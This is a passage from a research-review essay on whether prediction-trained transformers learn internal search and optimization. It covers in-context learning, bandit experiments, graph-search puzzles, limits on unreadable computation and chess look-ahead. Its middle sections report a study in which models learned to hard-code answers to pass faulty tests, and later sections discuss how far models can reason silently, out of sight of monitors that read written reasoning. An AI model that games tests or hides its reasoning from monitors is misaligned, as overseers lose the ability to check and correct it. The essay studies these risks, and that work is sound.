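*Context Collapse* pursues one of two explanations, that a transformer imitates gradient descent as it runs. The other is that it performs Bayesian inference, estimating which of many possible sources probably produced the text and predicting accordingly. Much of the evidence the paper cites for gradient descent comes from transformers trained on regression problems, where the two explanations are hard to separate. Under simple assumptions about the noise, the best Bayesian answer to such a problem is also the table of coefficients that minimizes squared error plus a penalty for large entries.

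Another experiment distinguishes the possible mechanisms more clearly. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed collection of random processes. Each process had ten states and its own table of probabilities for the next state. When the collection was small, the network identified the process from the prompt and retrieved a table stored in its weights, and it failed on processes outside the collection. When the collection was large, the network estimated the probabilities from what had followed earlier occurrences of the current state in the prompt, which also worked on new processes. With collections of intermediate size, the network first learned to estimate from the prompt and switched to retrieving stored tables with more training.

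This partly supports the argument by Hubinger and colleagues that varied environments favour working out answers at run time. Gibson and colleagues attribute the upper limit on memorizing to the number of tables the network can store, much as that argument predicts. They attribute the lower limit instead to how quickly training builds each of the competing mechanisms. With varied data, the network's run-time computation is closer to counting than to search.

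A large language model may well use several of these mechanisms, depending on the text. The experiments described here used small networks and artificial sequences, so it remains a conjecture that large models run gradient descent on their prompts. If they do, the objective of that gradient descent would still be to fit the prompt.

### Imitating a learner

Researchers have also used prediction to train networks that act. A common test is the bandit problem. A player faces several slot machines, called arms, with unknown average payouts, and has to divide a limited number of pulls between trying the arms and using the one that looks best.

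Laskin and colleagues introduced algorithm distillation in 2022. Experimenters first run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many different tasks and record every action and reward, from the poor early attempts to the competent later ones. They then train a transformer to predict each recorded action from everything that came before it. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025) describes one test on bandit problems, in which the network repeatedly chooses among "arms" with different average rewards. The best arms in the test were the opposite of those in training. The network's choices still improved as its record of pulls grew, even though its weights were fixed. A network that had only memorized which arms were usually best in training would have kept choosing badly.

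Wang and colleagues don't find this surprising, because the experimenters had trained the network to imitate learning algorithms. The training records showed actions improving in response to rewards, so a network that continues such a record accurately must also improve its actions.

### Predicting the best action

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to predict the best action in a task, rather than to imitate a learning algorithm. The network, called the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, sees a set of past actions and rewards from the task and is trained with the same log loss as a language model. In the simplest version, each task was a bandit with five arms. The experimenters drew the arms' average payouts at random, generated up to 500 noisy pulls, and labelled the arm with the highest true average as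 the best action.

When the trained network had to choose one arm using a fixed set of past pulls, it clearly beat the rule of taking the arm with the highest average, which can pick a worse arm after a few lucky pulls. It also matched the best standard algorithms when it played a new bandit from the beginning, adding each result to its input, although nobody had trained it to explore.

A smaller example shows where the exploration comes from. Suppose there are two arms that either pay or don't, and the payout chances in the training tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Arm A has paid on 3 of 5 pulls and arm B on 1 of 5. Among training tasks with this record, A is the better arm in about 88% of cases:

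$$P(p_A > p_B) = \int_0^1 60\,p^3(1-p)^2\,\bigl[1-(1-p)^6-6p(1-p)^5\bigr]\,dp = \tfrac{29}{33} \approx 0.88$$

The first factor describes how plausible each payout chance *p* is for A after 3 wins in 5, and the square brackets contain the probability that B's chance is lower than *p*. The average log loss is lowest, at 0.37, when the network gives A a probability of 0.88. A network that gave A 0.99 would average 0.57, because its loss would be large in the 12% of cases where B is better.

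If the player now picks an arm at random with these probabilities, it pulls B 12% of the time. If B pays, the probability that B is the better arm rises to about 0.21, and if it doesn't, the probability falls to about 0.09. The player explores while the evidence is weak and stops as the evidence becomes strong. This is Thompson sampling, an established algorithm that draws one guess about all the payouts from the posterior and pulls the arm that is best under that guess.

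Lee and colleagues prove that this equivalence holds much more generally, including for tasks in which an action changes the situation that follows, though for those tasks the proof requires a slightly modified form of training. The proof assumes that the network has fitted its training distribution perfectly. It covers the probabilities of the network's actions, but not how the network computes them.

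How much the player explores depends on how it uses the predictions. In the example, a player that always chose the more probable arm would pull A again and return to B only if A's record became bad enough. The same trained network can therefore lead to more or less exploration, depending on a few lines of code outside it.

### Why it seeks reward, and what the data had to contain

Training never updated the network's weights based on the rewards it earned. The network learned to seek reward because each training task had been solved in advance and labeled with the highest-reward action. If the labels had named the worst arm, the same training would have produced a network that settles on the arm with the lowest reward. Influencing anything would not have lowered the loss, but the function the network had to learn turns evidence about rewards into the action that earns the most.

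Lee and colleagues tested how well this carries over to new tasks in a simulated dark room, a grid of 100 squares where an agent earns a reward only on an unmarked goal square. They trained the network on some goals and tested it on 20 others. Given records of random wandering that had earned 1.1 points on average, the network earned 61.5. If the records included a step onto the goal, it went straight there. In a variant with three tasks, the training data contained expert routes for only two, and the network could combine pieces of those routes into a route for the third.

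The network can also do better than the algorithm that collected its records. In one experiment, the payouts of different arms were related in a way that the collecting algorithm ignored. The network learned to use this relationship and explored almost as efficiently as an algorithm that knew about it from the start. The training labels gave the arm that was actually best, so this result does not show that a network can outperform whatever it imitates.

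It is less clear whether the network ranks outcomes. If it chooses an arm for its expected payout, it meets all three conditions in a very small world. But it could instead learn a rule that converts a record of wins and losses directly into probabilities of pulling each arm, without forecasting what any pull will bring. Its behaviour is better evidence than the Pong example because it adapts to tasks where its old moves would fail, but researchers would have to examine its internal calculations to tell which it does.

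Wang and colleagues studied transformers that take a record of situations and rewards and estimate how much reward will follow a given situation. Earlier experiments had found that training can make each layer carry out one round of temporal difference learning, which revises the estimate for a situation using the reward just received and the estimate for the next situation. Wang and colleagues proved that weights that implement this method reach the lowest possible training loss, even when the loss compares the estimate with the total reward that followed. A planner could use these estimates to choose between options, but this network only produces them.

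Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* that both ways of training a network to act have strict data requirements. Algorithm distillation needs complete learning histories, from random play to near-optimal play, across many tasks. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer needs the best action as a label, although Lee and colleagues found that labels from another trained agent worked almost as well.

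The records the network reads can be poor as long as the labels are good. Lee and colleagues show that which algorithm collected the records makes no difference if that algorithm chose its actions using only what it had already seen. The collection method can matter if the collector knew more than that. When the experimenters mixed in choices by an expert who knew the best arm, the trained network became more cautious and behaved like an algorithm that prefers arms with a reliable record.

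When Dong and colleagues trained a network simply to copy mediocre actions, it explored new tasks badly. They got much better results by counting good actions more heavily in the loss. Each recorded action received a weight of

$$w = \exp\!\left(\frac{A}{\eta}\right)$$

where *A* estimates how much better the action was than the collector's usual behaviour and η controls how strongly this matters. With η = 1, an action with an advantage of 1 counts about 2.7 times as much as an average one, and an action with a disadvantage of 1 counts about 0.37 times as much. In many tests, the resulting network did about as well as one trained on optimal labels. But the weights bring reward back into the loss, so this is no longer plain prediction of a record. Dong and colleagues also think it highly unlikely that a network could infer near-optimal actions from random behaviour alone.

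Ordinary text includes problems with correct answers, annotated games by strong players, and logs in which a programmer tries one fix after another until something works. These probably supply some of the necessary training data. A language model could learn to continue all of them in a reward-seeking way when the prompt calls for it. The bandit results make this plausible, but every label in those experiments reflected the same kind of goal, whereas the people who write text pursue many different goals.

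### Clean answers and a taste for loopholes

Training examples can also pass on a tendency that their final answers don't show. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, 2025), a language model trained only on honest solutions became more likely to cheat.

The model was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. It received programming problems with some test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program would fail that test, so the model could pass every test only by writing code that recognised the particular input and returned the wrong answer, which the experimenters count as a hack.

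The researchers first asked the model to solve the problems under an instruction to pass every test, even if that meant writing special cases for incorrect tests. It cheated 28% of the time. To build the training data, they sampled ten attempts at each problem, selected honest ones and removed any remaining hacks, checking many by hand. This left 146 examples, each with the model's written reasoning and its honest program. They then deleted the instruction that encouraged cheating and trained the model to reproduce the examples without it.

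On new problems of the same kind, the retrained model cheated significantly more often than the original. When the experimenters trained on the same honest examples but left the instruction in place, the model cheated less than before.

The most likely cause is the written reasoning, because the model was trained on it as well as on the programs. In half of the reasoning texts the model mentioned the test cases, in 32% it said it intended to pass them, and in 20% it noticed that one was wrong. In one example, a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model wrote that it could add a condition to work around the error, but then submitted a correct program. None of the final programs gamed the tests, but the training also taught the model to think about getting round them when nobody had asked it to.

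The model might instead have picked up hidden patterns from text written by a copy of itself. To check, the experimenters trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. Cheating increased in GPT-4o and decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with. But in every case the model cheated more than one trained with the instruction left in, so hidden patterns can't be the whole explanation.

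Readers of *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* objected that a language model had judged which answers were honest and could have missed some hacks. Ariana Azarbal replied that she had found and removed two or three, and that the effect had first appeared in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. Another reader questioned the claim that training on honest examples without the instruction produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on nothing but hacks. The ordinary training had kept the instruction, so it may mainly have taught the model to cheat when told to, which makes it a weak comparison. Several readers wanted to see the model trained on the programs without the reasoning, and Azarbal agreed that this would be a valuable test. Without that test, the role of the reasoning is well supported but unconfirmed.

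This weakens the argument that imitation is safe because the loss penalizes tricks missing from the data. The penalty still applied to the final programs, yet the model learned to cheat more. The argument depends on demonstrators not looking for loopholes, but here the demonstrator was a model instructed to find them. A commenter concluded that developers should treat anything a model writes under a bad instruction as contaminated, even after filtering.

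The experiment offers little evidence of a learned optimizer, because a habit of mentioning tests and then acting on that thought could produce the same behaviour. The experimenters say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

Training on records that contain cheating can lead a model to cheat in ways the records didn't show, although this depends on the model. EleutherAI, a research group that studies open models, built a set of about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. Its *Investigating reward hacking* trained models on demonstrations of some exploits and tested them on others. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models carried the tendency over to new problems much more readily than Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, which improved significantly at the unfamiliar exploits only when the prompt explicitly asked them to hack. Both families learned from the demonstrations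 under a prediction loss, so the difference must come partly from the models' earlier training.

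## How much search fits in one forward pass

The model that learned to cheat from honest examples wrote out its reasoning first, so the experimenters could read its reasoning about the tests. A network can also compare options inside a single forward pass, which leaves no text to read. Researchers have used puzzles, mathematical bounds on the architecture, and exam questions that a model has to answer immediately to study how much comparison fits in one pass.

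### A puzzle that needs look-ahead

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a puzzle on what they call a path-star graph, which has one numbered point in the centre and several branches of equal length running outward. The network receives the lines that make up the branches, in random order, along with the centre and the end point of one branch. It must output the path from the centre to that end point.

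Suppose the lines are 8–15, 17–4, 26–3, 9–22, 17–12, 31–8, 4–9, 12–26 and 17–31, the centre is 17 and the goal is 15. Points 4, 12 and 31 all touch the centre, and each begins a branch of three points, so nothing near the centre shows which one is right. The easiest method is to work backwards. Point 15 is joined to 8, 8 to 31, and 31 to the centre, so the path starts with 31. The numbers are random and the branches look alike, so a network that doesn't link these lines together can only guess. With *k* branches, it will be right 1/*k* of the time, or one time in three here.

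Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks on 200,000 such graphs, including small transformers, a larger transformer already trained on English text, and Mamba, a different type of network. The networks fitted their training graphs perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they found the right path about 1/*k* of the time.

Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute this to teacher forcing, which always gives the network the correct earlier points. Once the network has 31, it can find 8 with one lookup in the list, and then 15 with another. It quickly learns these lookups, and then only the choice of the first point requires look-ahead. A network at this stage gives 4, 12 and 31 a probability of one third each. Its loss is 1.10 on the first point and almost nothing on the other two, so its average loss is only 0.37 per point even though it takes the wrong branch two times in three. The researchers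 checked this explanation by giving trained networks a randomly chosen first point. The networks almost always followed that branch to its end.

The loss on the first point gives training little guidance. The network needs several correct lookups in a row, and one wrong lookup makes the answer wrong, so getting most of them right lowers the loss no more than getting none right. If training had to choose among 10 possible operations at each of 5 steps, only one of the 100,000 combinations would lower the loss. Networks that learned to give the path in reverse, starting from the goal, solved the puzzle, because each point then takes one lookup.

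Changing the training target can also remove the failure. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. It solved close to 100% of the graphs for every shape they tried. So a transformer is capable of the look-ahead, and the failure comes from what next-token training rewards on this puzzle.

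### Easy cases mixed with hard ones

Next-token training can also succeed with the right examples. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) used a wider range of graphs, in which one-way lines can branch and rejoin. They trained a network with the ordinary log loss to predict the next point on a path from a start to a goal. They rated each puzzle's difficulty by how many steps ahead a solver must look to tell which way to go.

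Puzzles on randomly generated graphs can usually be solved with one or two steps of search. A six-layer transformer trained on such graphs did badly on puzzles that needed five steps, even though its training data included some. When the training graphs were instead generated so that every number of steps up to 20 was equally common, the same kind of network was almost perfect on new graphs after 883 million examples. A network trained on puzzles of up to 12 steps also solved those that needed 13 or 14, but not longer ones.

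For every point in the graph, the successful networks store a set of points that can be reached from it, and each layer merges sets. If one layer has established that 1 leads to 3 and that 3 leads to 5, the next can add 5 to the set for 1. The distance covered can therefore double with every layer. The experimenters worked this out by changing individual attention weights to see which ones mattered, then using activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with one from another input, to see what information each important weight depended on. This merging procedure accounted for almost all the puzzles they examined in trained networks, and they did not find it in an untrained one.

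This is good evidence that a prediction loss alone can produce a network that compares candidates. The network works out where several possible next points lead and picks one that leads to the goal. But the goal comes with each puzzle, and the consequences are only lines in a list. The networks could also read their input in both directions, while a language model reads only what came before. However, Saparov and colleagues found the same difficulties with larger graphs in networks built more like language models.

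Saparov and colleagues trained transformers to search graphs. With eight layers, the share of training runs that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. When the graphs were fixed at 31 points, larger networks did not do clearly better. Saparov and colleagues concluded that making transformers bigger would not by itself teach them to search reliably.

The architecture is not what stops them at these sizes. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that a transformer with *k* layers, where *k* is at least 3, can look ahead

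$$1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps, so eight layers are enough for 33. Their construction also doubles its reach with each extra layer. The proof establishes only that suitable weights exist. Ma and Sojoudi also proved that training can teach a two-layer transformer to search, but that network writes down every point it visits, and they chose its training examples carefully.

### Discovering a method and executing it

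*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) distinguishes discovering a strategy from executing one, which can explain why networks fail completely on some puzzles and succeed almost perfectly on similar ones. A network can execute a strategy if some setting of its weights implements it, but it discovers the strategy only if training reaches those weights. When easy and hard puzzles are mixed, a network can learn from the easy ones to look two steps ahead, and a longer puzzle then needs only one more repetition of the same operation. When every puzzle needs five steps, looking two steps ahead does not lower the loss.

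To test discovery, Xu and colleagues trained each network on star graphs of a single depth, meaning the number of points on each branch, and asked only for the first point. The graph worked through above has depth three. They left out depth two because the right answer is then simply the point next to the goal. Since guessing is easier with fewer branches, they converted accuracy into a score that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers:

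$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. A network counted as capable at a given depth if it beat guessing for at least one number of branches, by a margin that chance would produce less than once in 100,000 tests. This standard is generous, since a network could meet it while getting many puzzles wrong.

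| Network | How it learned the puzzle | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million weights | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B and Qwen 3-8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

OpenAI doesn't let outsiders fine-tune GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues could only prompt it. With written reasoning switched off and no solved examples in the prompt, it reached depth five.

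The small transformer had eight layers. Increasing this to 32, adding attention heads, or widening the hidden state did not get it to depth four. During training, the networks usually learned first to name any point touching the centre, which brings accuracy up to 1/*k*. They then either learned the full method quite suddenly or began to memorize their training graphs. The number of steps along each branch mattered more than the size of the graph. GPT-4o solved graphs with ten branches of three points (31 points in total) but failed on graphs with two branches of six (13 points).

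The large models could carry out deeper searches than they could learn from direct training. When Xu and colleagues trained them directly on graphs of depth six, seven or eight, they never did better than guessing. Yet models trained only at depth five could solve some new graphs up to depth eight. On deeper graphs, many of their wrong answers were points on the correct branch but not next to the centre, as would happen if a network traced back from the goal and stopped too soon. Such points made up 95% of Qwen 2.5-7B's errors.

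The task became much easier when the models wrote out the steps. After Xu and colleagues trained the large models to list the points from the goal back towards the centre, the models solved graphs of depth 20, the greatest depth tried, after only 20 training updates. Xu and colleagues also trained the small transformer this way, then gradually removed the written steps from its examples so that it had to do them internally. It reached depth six on graphs with two branches, twice the depth it had reached unaided, but it did no better on graphs with more branches.

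A model can succeed on a star graph without search by tracing back from the goal along a single line, which never requires comparing branches. At depth three, with three or more branches, the small transformer's attention was concentrated on the lines between the goal and the centre, as expected if it was tracing back. Tracing back is look-ahead, but it does not meet the comparison condition for ranking outcomes. Working outwards from the centre would require comparing branches, but it is unlikely to be easier, because it takes just as many steps in sequence and the network has to keep track of every branch.

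The Qwen results are the most relevant to prediction because Xu and colleagues started from Alibaba's base models, which have had no instruction tuning, and fine-tuned them with the prediction loss. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 had also been through preference training and other reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from their results how much look-ahead comes from prediction alone.

It is hard to say which of these experiments ordinary text resembles. Text contains problems of every length, which should help a network build up from short ones, as in the balanced graphs. But long problems whose intermediate steps aren't written out are probably rare, as they were in the random graphs, where the network never learned them. If so, pretraining should teach a few steps of look-ahead and leave longer chains mostly unlearned. Star graphs also lack the familiar patterns that make many real problems easier,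 including those that may help with look-ahead in chess or with choosing a rhyme before writing the line. Xu and colleagues don't rule out that more training data would raise the depths they measured, and GPT-4o had only 100 training graphs.

### Networks that reuse their hidden state

Feeding a transformer's output back in as input lets it repeat a search step without learning that step again in every layer. *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) compared five small networks built on the same four-layer transformer. Each network read a shuffled list of statements of the form "A is B" and had to decide which of two candidates followed from a starting term. The training puzzles required chaining three to six statements, and the hardest test puzzles required seven to twelve.

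One network answered immediately, one wrote out a proof first, and one read six meaningless "pause" tokens before answering. The other two used hidden states in place of written steps. Each took the list of numbers from its last layer and fed it back in as the next input, without turning it into a word, until it had six such states. One of these two then had to answer from the six states alone, without access to the question.

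All the networks did fairly well on three to six steps, but the two that reused their hidden states clearly did best on longer chains. The network that wrote proofs did worst, even though it was trained on correct proofs. A proof starts with the first statement in the chain, so the network had to choose a direction before it had written anything. When Cheng and Zhang changed how many statements led into and out of each option, without changing the right answer, the network's choices changed. It had learned a shortcut that worked on the training puzzles. In the star graphs, by contrast, the written steps ran backwards from the goal, so there was only one way to go.

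Cheng and Zhang then tested whether the hidden states carried out a search. They made pairs of puzzles that differed only in where two statements led, which changed the correct answer from one candidate to the other. They copied a hidden state from the run on one puzzle into the run on the other. If the network works outwards from the starting term, a change near the start should affect the early states, and a change further along should affect only later ones. They found this pattern clearly in the network that couldn't reread the question, less clearly in the other network that reused its hidden state, and not at all in the one with pause tokens.

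They also located the parts responsible, eight of the network's 20 components. With only those eight active during the repeated steps, the network made the same choice as the intact network on 90.9% of the longer puzzles. With those eight removed, it did so on 52.7%, close to chance for a choice between two candidates. One attention head finds statements whose left-hand term is already reachable and retrieves the right-hand term. A later component helps add the result to the hidden state for the next round. A round can cover more than one statement, so six rounds could handle chains of twelve.

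The training used only the next-token loss, with no examples of the search steps and no reward. The network still learned a real search, in which it expands a set of reachable terms and checks the candidates against it. The experimenters had built repeated steps into the network, which largely determined where the search took place. Cheng and Zhang point out that their networks were small and the task artificial, and they leave open whether large models would learn the same thing. If developers built repeated steps into a language model, it could search much further without writing anything that people could read.

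### Limits set by the architecture

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes opaque serial depth as a measure of how much unreadable computation a model's design allows. It is the length of the longest chain of operations, each depending on the one before, that can run between two points where people can read what the model is doing. In an ordinary language model, those points are the tokens.

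To count operations fairly, they treat the network as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding two numbers or applying a function to one number. Operations that can run in parallel count as one step, and the number of steps is the circuit's depth. For example, a tiny network might have one input, two layers of four units and one output. The first layer takes 2 steps because it multiplies and then applies a function. The second takes 4 because it multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds and applies a function. The output takes 3 because it multiplies and adds in two rounds, so the total depth is 9. The network's true depth is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that gives the same outputs. Nobody knows how to find that circuit, so counting the steps in a known circuit gives only an upper limit.

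For Gemma 3, a family of open language models from Google, the limit ranges from 4,490 for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest. The largest model's limit on a text of *T* tokens is

$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$$

A text of 131,072 tokens therefore adds only 340 operations to the limit, because attention can combine information from many tokens in parallel. Other designs allow much longer chains. In the table, *L* is the number of layers, *T* is the number of tokens and *D* is the length of the list of numbers the network keeps for each token.

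| Design | How opaque serial depth grows |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | *L* × (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from token to token | (*L* + *T*) × log *D* |
| Transformer that reasons in hidden states for *C* steps | *C* × *L* × (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Model with a lasting memory that people can't read | No limit |

Cheng and Zhang's hidden-state networks belong in the third row, with *C* equal to six. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent designs so that people can still follow a model's reasoning by reading it.

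The Gemma figures count elementary operations, and one search step takes many of them. If looking up a line in a graph took 300 operations, the largest model's limit would allow 38 lookups in a row, far more than any language model managed on the star graphs. The limit is therefore too loose to show that a model can't search deeply in one pass. It is more useful for comparing designs, and for comparing silent computation with written reasoning. A model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning can run more than 11 million operations in sequence, but people can read that reasoning.

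Jiashu He, Jinxuan Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Ceiling of a Task* that a transformer run a fixed number of times is equivalent to a shallow circuit, however it was trained. On a task that shallow circuits can't solve, replacing a model's written reasoning with filler must therefore reduce its accuracy to what a shallow circuit could achieve. One such task is tracking the order of five cards through a long list of shuffles, each chosen from a set of 60. Small transformers that wrote down the order after each shuffle solved lists of every length tried, up to 128, but fell to chance when the experimenters erased the written steps. Networks trained without the steps solved only short lists, though adding layers let them solve somewhat longer ones.

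Erasing the reasoning of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights lowered their accuracy on competition mathematics by 52 to 82 percentage points. This result fits the theory but doesn't test it precisely, because nobody knows how well a shallow circuit could do on those problems.

Such theorems describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they don't give the length at which a particular model will fail. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) calculates that a related theorem would guarantee failure for Qwen 2.5-7B only on prompts whose length is a number with more than 10³⁴ digits. Practical limits appear much sooner. Qwen 2.5-32B solved 94% of a set of grade-school word problems with written reasoning and 40% without it. Accuracy without reasoning fell steadily as problems needed more sequential steps, while accuracy with reasoning hardly changed.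 On a broad test of knowledge, reasoning raised the score only from 82% to 84%, perhaps partly because the model had already seen some of the questions in training.

### What filler adds

Meaningless extra tokens can help some models, which at first seems to conflict with these limits. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Ryan Greenblatt had models answer mathematics problems immediately, sometimes after adding a count such as "1 2 3" to the prompt or repeating the question. On 907 fairly easy competition problems, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right without these additions, and 51% with either a count to 300 or five copies of the question. Dots or nonsense Latin worked about as well as a count. On generated arithmetic problems, adding a count to 100 raised Opus 4.5's score from 47% to 59%.

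Filler in the prompt lets a model do more computation in parallel, but not more steps in sequence, because every token still passes through the same fixed layers. The extra tokens could help the model compare candidates. To score five candidates at a single token, a network needs five copies of the scoring calculation in its weights, whereas with five tokens it can use the same weights on a different candidate at each one. Filler might therefore let a model consider more options without looking further ahead along any of them.

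Greenblatt's results don't show that models use it that way. He notes that they are consistent with filler helping only with arithmetic. The size of the benefit also varies a lot. Repeating the question raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the arithmetic problems from 53% to 68%, but counting to 100 lowered it to 32%. OpenAI's GPT-4o gained nothing from either. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 91% of the competition problems when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

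### Minutes of human work

Puzzles show how many steps a model can take, but not how much useful work it can do without writing out its reasoning. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) measured that work in human time in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They gave 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), questions from 43 tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills, and blocked any written reasoning before the answer. They estimated how long each question would take a person with a calculator, pencil and paper. For each model, they then fitted a curve of success rate against human time and found the human time at which the success rate is 50%.

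For GPT-5.5, that time is about three minutes. It has doubled about every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval from 167 to 691 days. As a check, they replaced human time with the number of reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, needed for the same question. GPT-5.5 could silently answer questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, and that token count has doubled about every 437 days. If the trend in human time continues, models would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Developers have released stronger models since GPT-5.5, so the time for the best models is probably already longer than three minutes.

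The human times are the weakest part of the method. Ward and colleagues had measurements for some tests and ran small trials for others, but relied on estimates from Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. They found a similar trend when they kept only the questions with measured times. Some questions also test recall. Others require long answers or several turns, so a model may run many passes even if it writes no reasoning. But the ban on written reasoning may have lowered the models' scores, because most of them normally reason in writing. For that reason, and because a model could learn to hide reasoning in ordinary-looking text, Ward and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound on hidden reasoning.

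A task that takes a person three minutes may involve much less than three minutes of search. Some of the time may go to arithmetic, which a network can partly do in parallel, or to recalling a fact that the network has memorised. A person could trace a branch of eight points through a short list in much less than three minutes, and GPT-5.4 failed at that depth. Ward and colleagues think three minutes might be enough for a single decision, such as whether to obey an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but is probably too little to work out a complicated long-term plan to gain power.

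A model's ability to reason silently comes from all of its training, and most of the recent models in the study have had a great deal of reinforcement learning on top of prediction. The three-minute estimate therefore applies to finished products and doesn't show how much silent reasoning prediction alone would produce. It also leaves out most of what these models can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had earlier found that the length of software tasks models can complete with written reasoning doubled every 182 days, about twice as fast as the length they can complete silently. In November 2026 it put the doubling time with written reasoning at about 3.6 months. Ward and colleagues attribute most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning.

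Long searches by current models therefore run mainly through text. A monitor that reads the text can catch a model comparing plans by their effects if the model writes its reasoning in a form that people can follow. The proof by Jiashu He and colleagues shows that on some tasks the content of the written steps must contribute to the computation, but the steps could still be in a code that people can't follow.

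## Inspecting networks trained to imitate game play

Researchers designed star graphs so that a network could not solve them by guessing. Chess is a more natural test, since strong players look several moves ahead. A chess network can pick a move in one forward pass. The clearest evidence of look-ahead in a network trained by imitation comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that is among the strongest chess engines.

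### Labels that come from a search

Leela joins a neural network to a search program. The network reads a position and produces two outputs. Its policy head gives every legal move a probability, and its value head gives the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. The search program uses both to explore possible continuations, one new position at a time. At each branching point it follows the move *a* with the highest score under a rule that Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) set out in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*:

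$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1 + N(a)}$$

*P*(*a*) is the policy head's probability for the move, and *N*(*a*) is the number of times the search has visited it. *Q*(*a*) is the value head's average estimate, over the positions reached through the move, of the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. The constant *c* sets how heavily the policy head's probability counts.

Suppose *c* is 2 and the search has made 100 visits. A solid developing move has a probability of 0.6, 80 visits and an average evaluation of 0.1, so it scores 0.25. A queen sacrifice has a probability of 0.05 and 4 visits, but an average evaluation of 0.9, so it scores 1.1. The search visits the sacrifice next, and will visit it many more times if its average evaluation stays high.

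When the search ends, the developers record the share of visits π(*a*) that each move received, and train the policy head to reproduce those shares:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_a \pi(a)\,\log p(a)$$

If every search visit had gone to one move, this loss would be the language-model loss with that move in place of the next token. Most of this section discusses a Leela network that the developers trained on searches guided by an earlier Leela network, so its own moves never affected its training data.

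The label for each position therefore comes from comparing many lines of play, but the network is not given those lines. It has to reproduce the label from the position alone, and working out some of the lines itself would help. Models in the bandit experiments learned reward-seeking in much the same way, from labels that identified the best arm in advance.

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) used one network design to imitate both search and human play. They trained one family of models on Leela's visit counts and another, Maia-3, on fast online games between people, with both players' ratings as an extra input. The largest Maia-3 model predicts the move a person played 57.1% of the time, which requires predicting blunders as well as plans. The look-ahead experiments below all used networks trained on search, so they don't show how much look-ahead a network would learn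 from human moves.

### Look-ahead along one line

Leela's network is a transformer that treats the 64 squares of the board as its tokens. This helps experimenters a great deal, because information about a move tends to be in the activations for the squares involved.

Jenner and colleagues looked for look-ahead in positions where a player would need it. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each with one winning move. They removed those that a much smaller Leela network could solve, those that the large network failed, and those where the opponent's reply was hard to predict, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. The rook move is the third, counting each side's turn as a move.

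To test whether the network uses information about that third move, they changed each position slightly, for example by removing a pawn, so that the winning move no longer worked. They chose changes that hardly affected the small network's output, so that simple rules would mostly miss the difference. Then they ran the large network on the original position and used activation patching to replace its activations with those from the altered position, one square and one layer at a time.

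Replacing the activations on the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Replacing those on the most damaging of the 61 other squares in each puzzle, which exclude the altered square and the first move's landing square, lowered the log-odds by 0.55 on average.

They also found that one attention head in layer 12 often moves this information from the third move's landing square to the first move's, where the network needs it to choose its move. Setting the single attention weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. Other heads have attention patterns that match how a knight, bishop or rook moves. When the experimenters stopped the heads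 for the relevant piece from reading the consequences of the third move, the log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tried this on.

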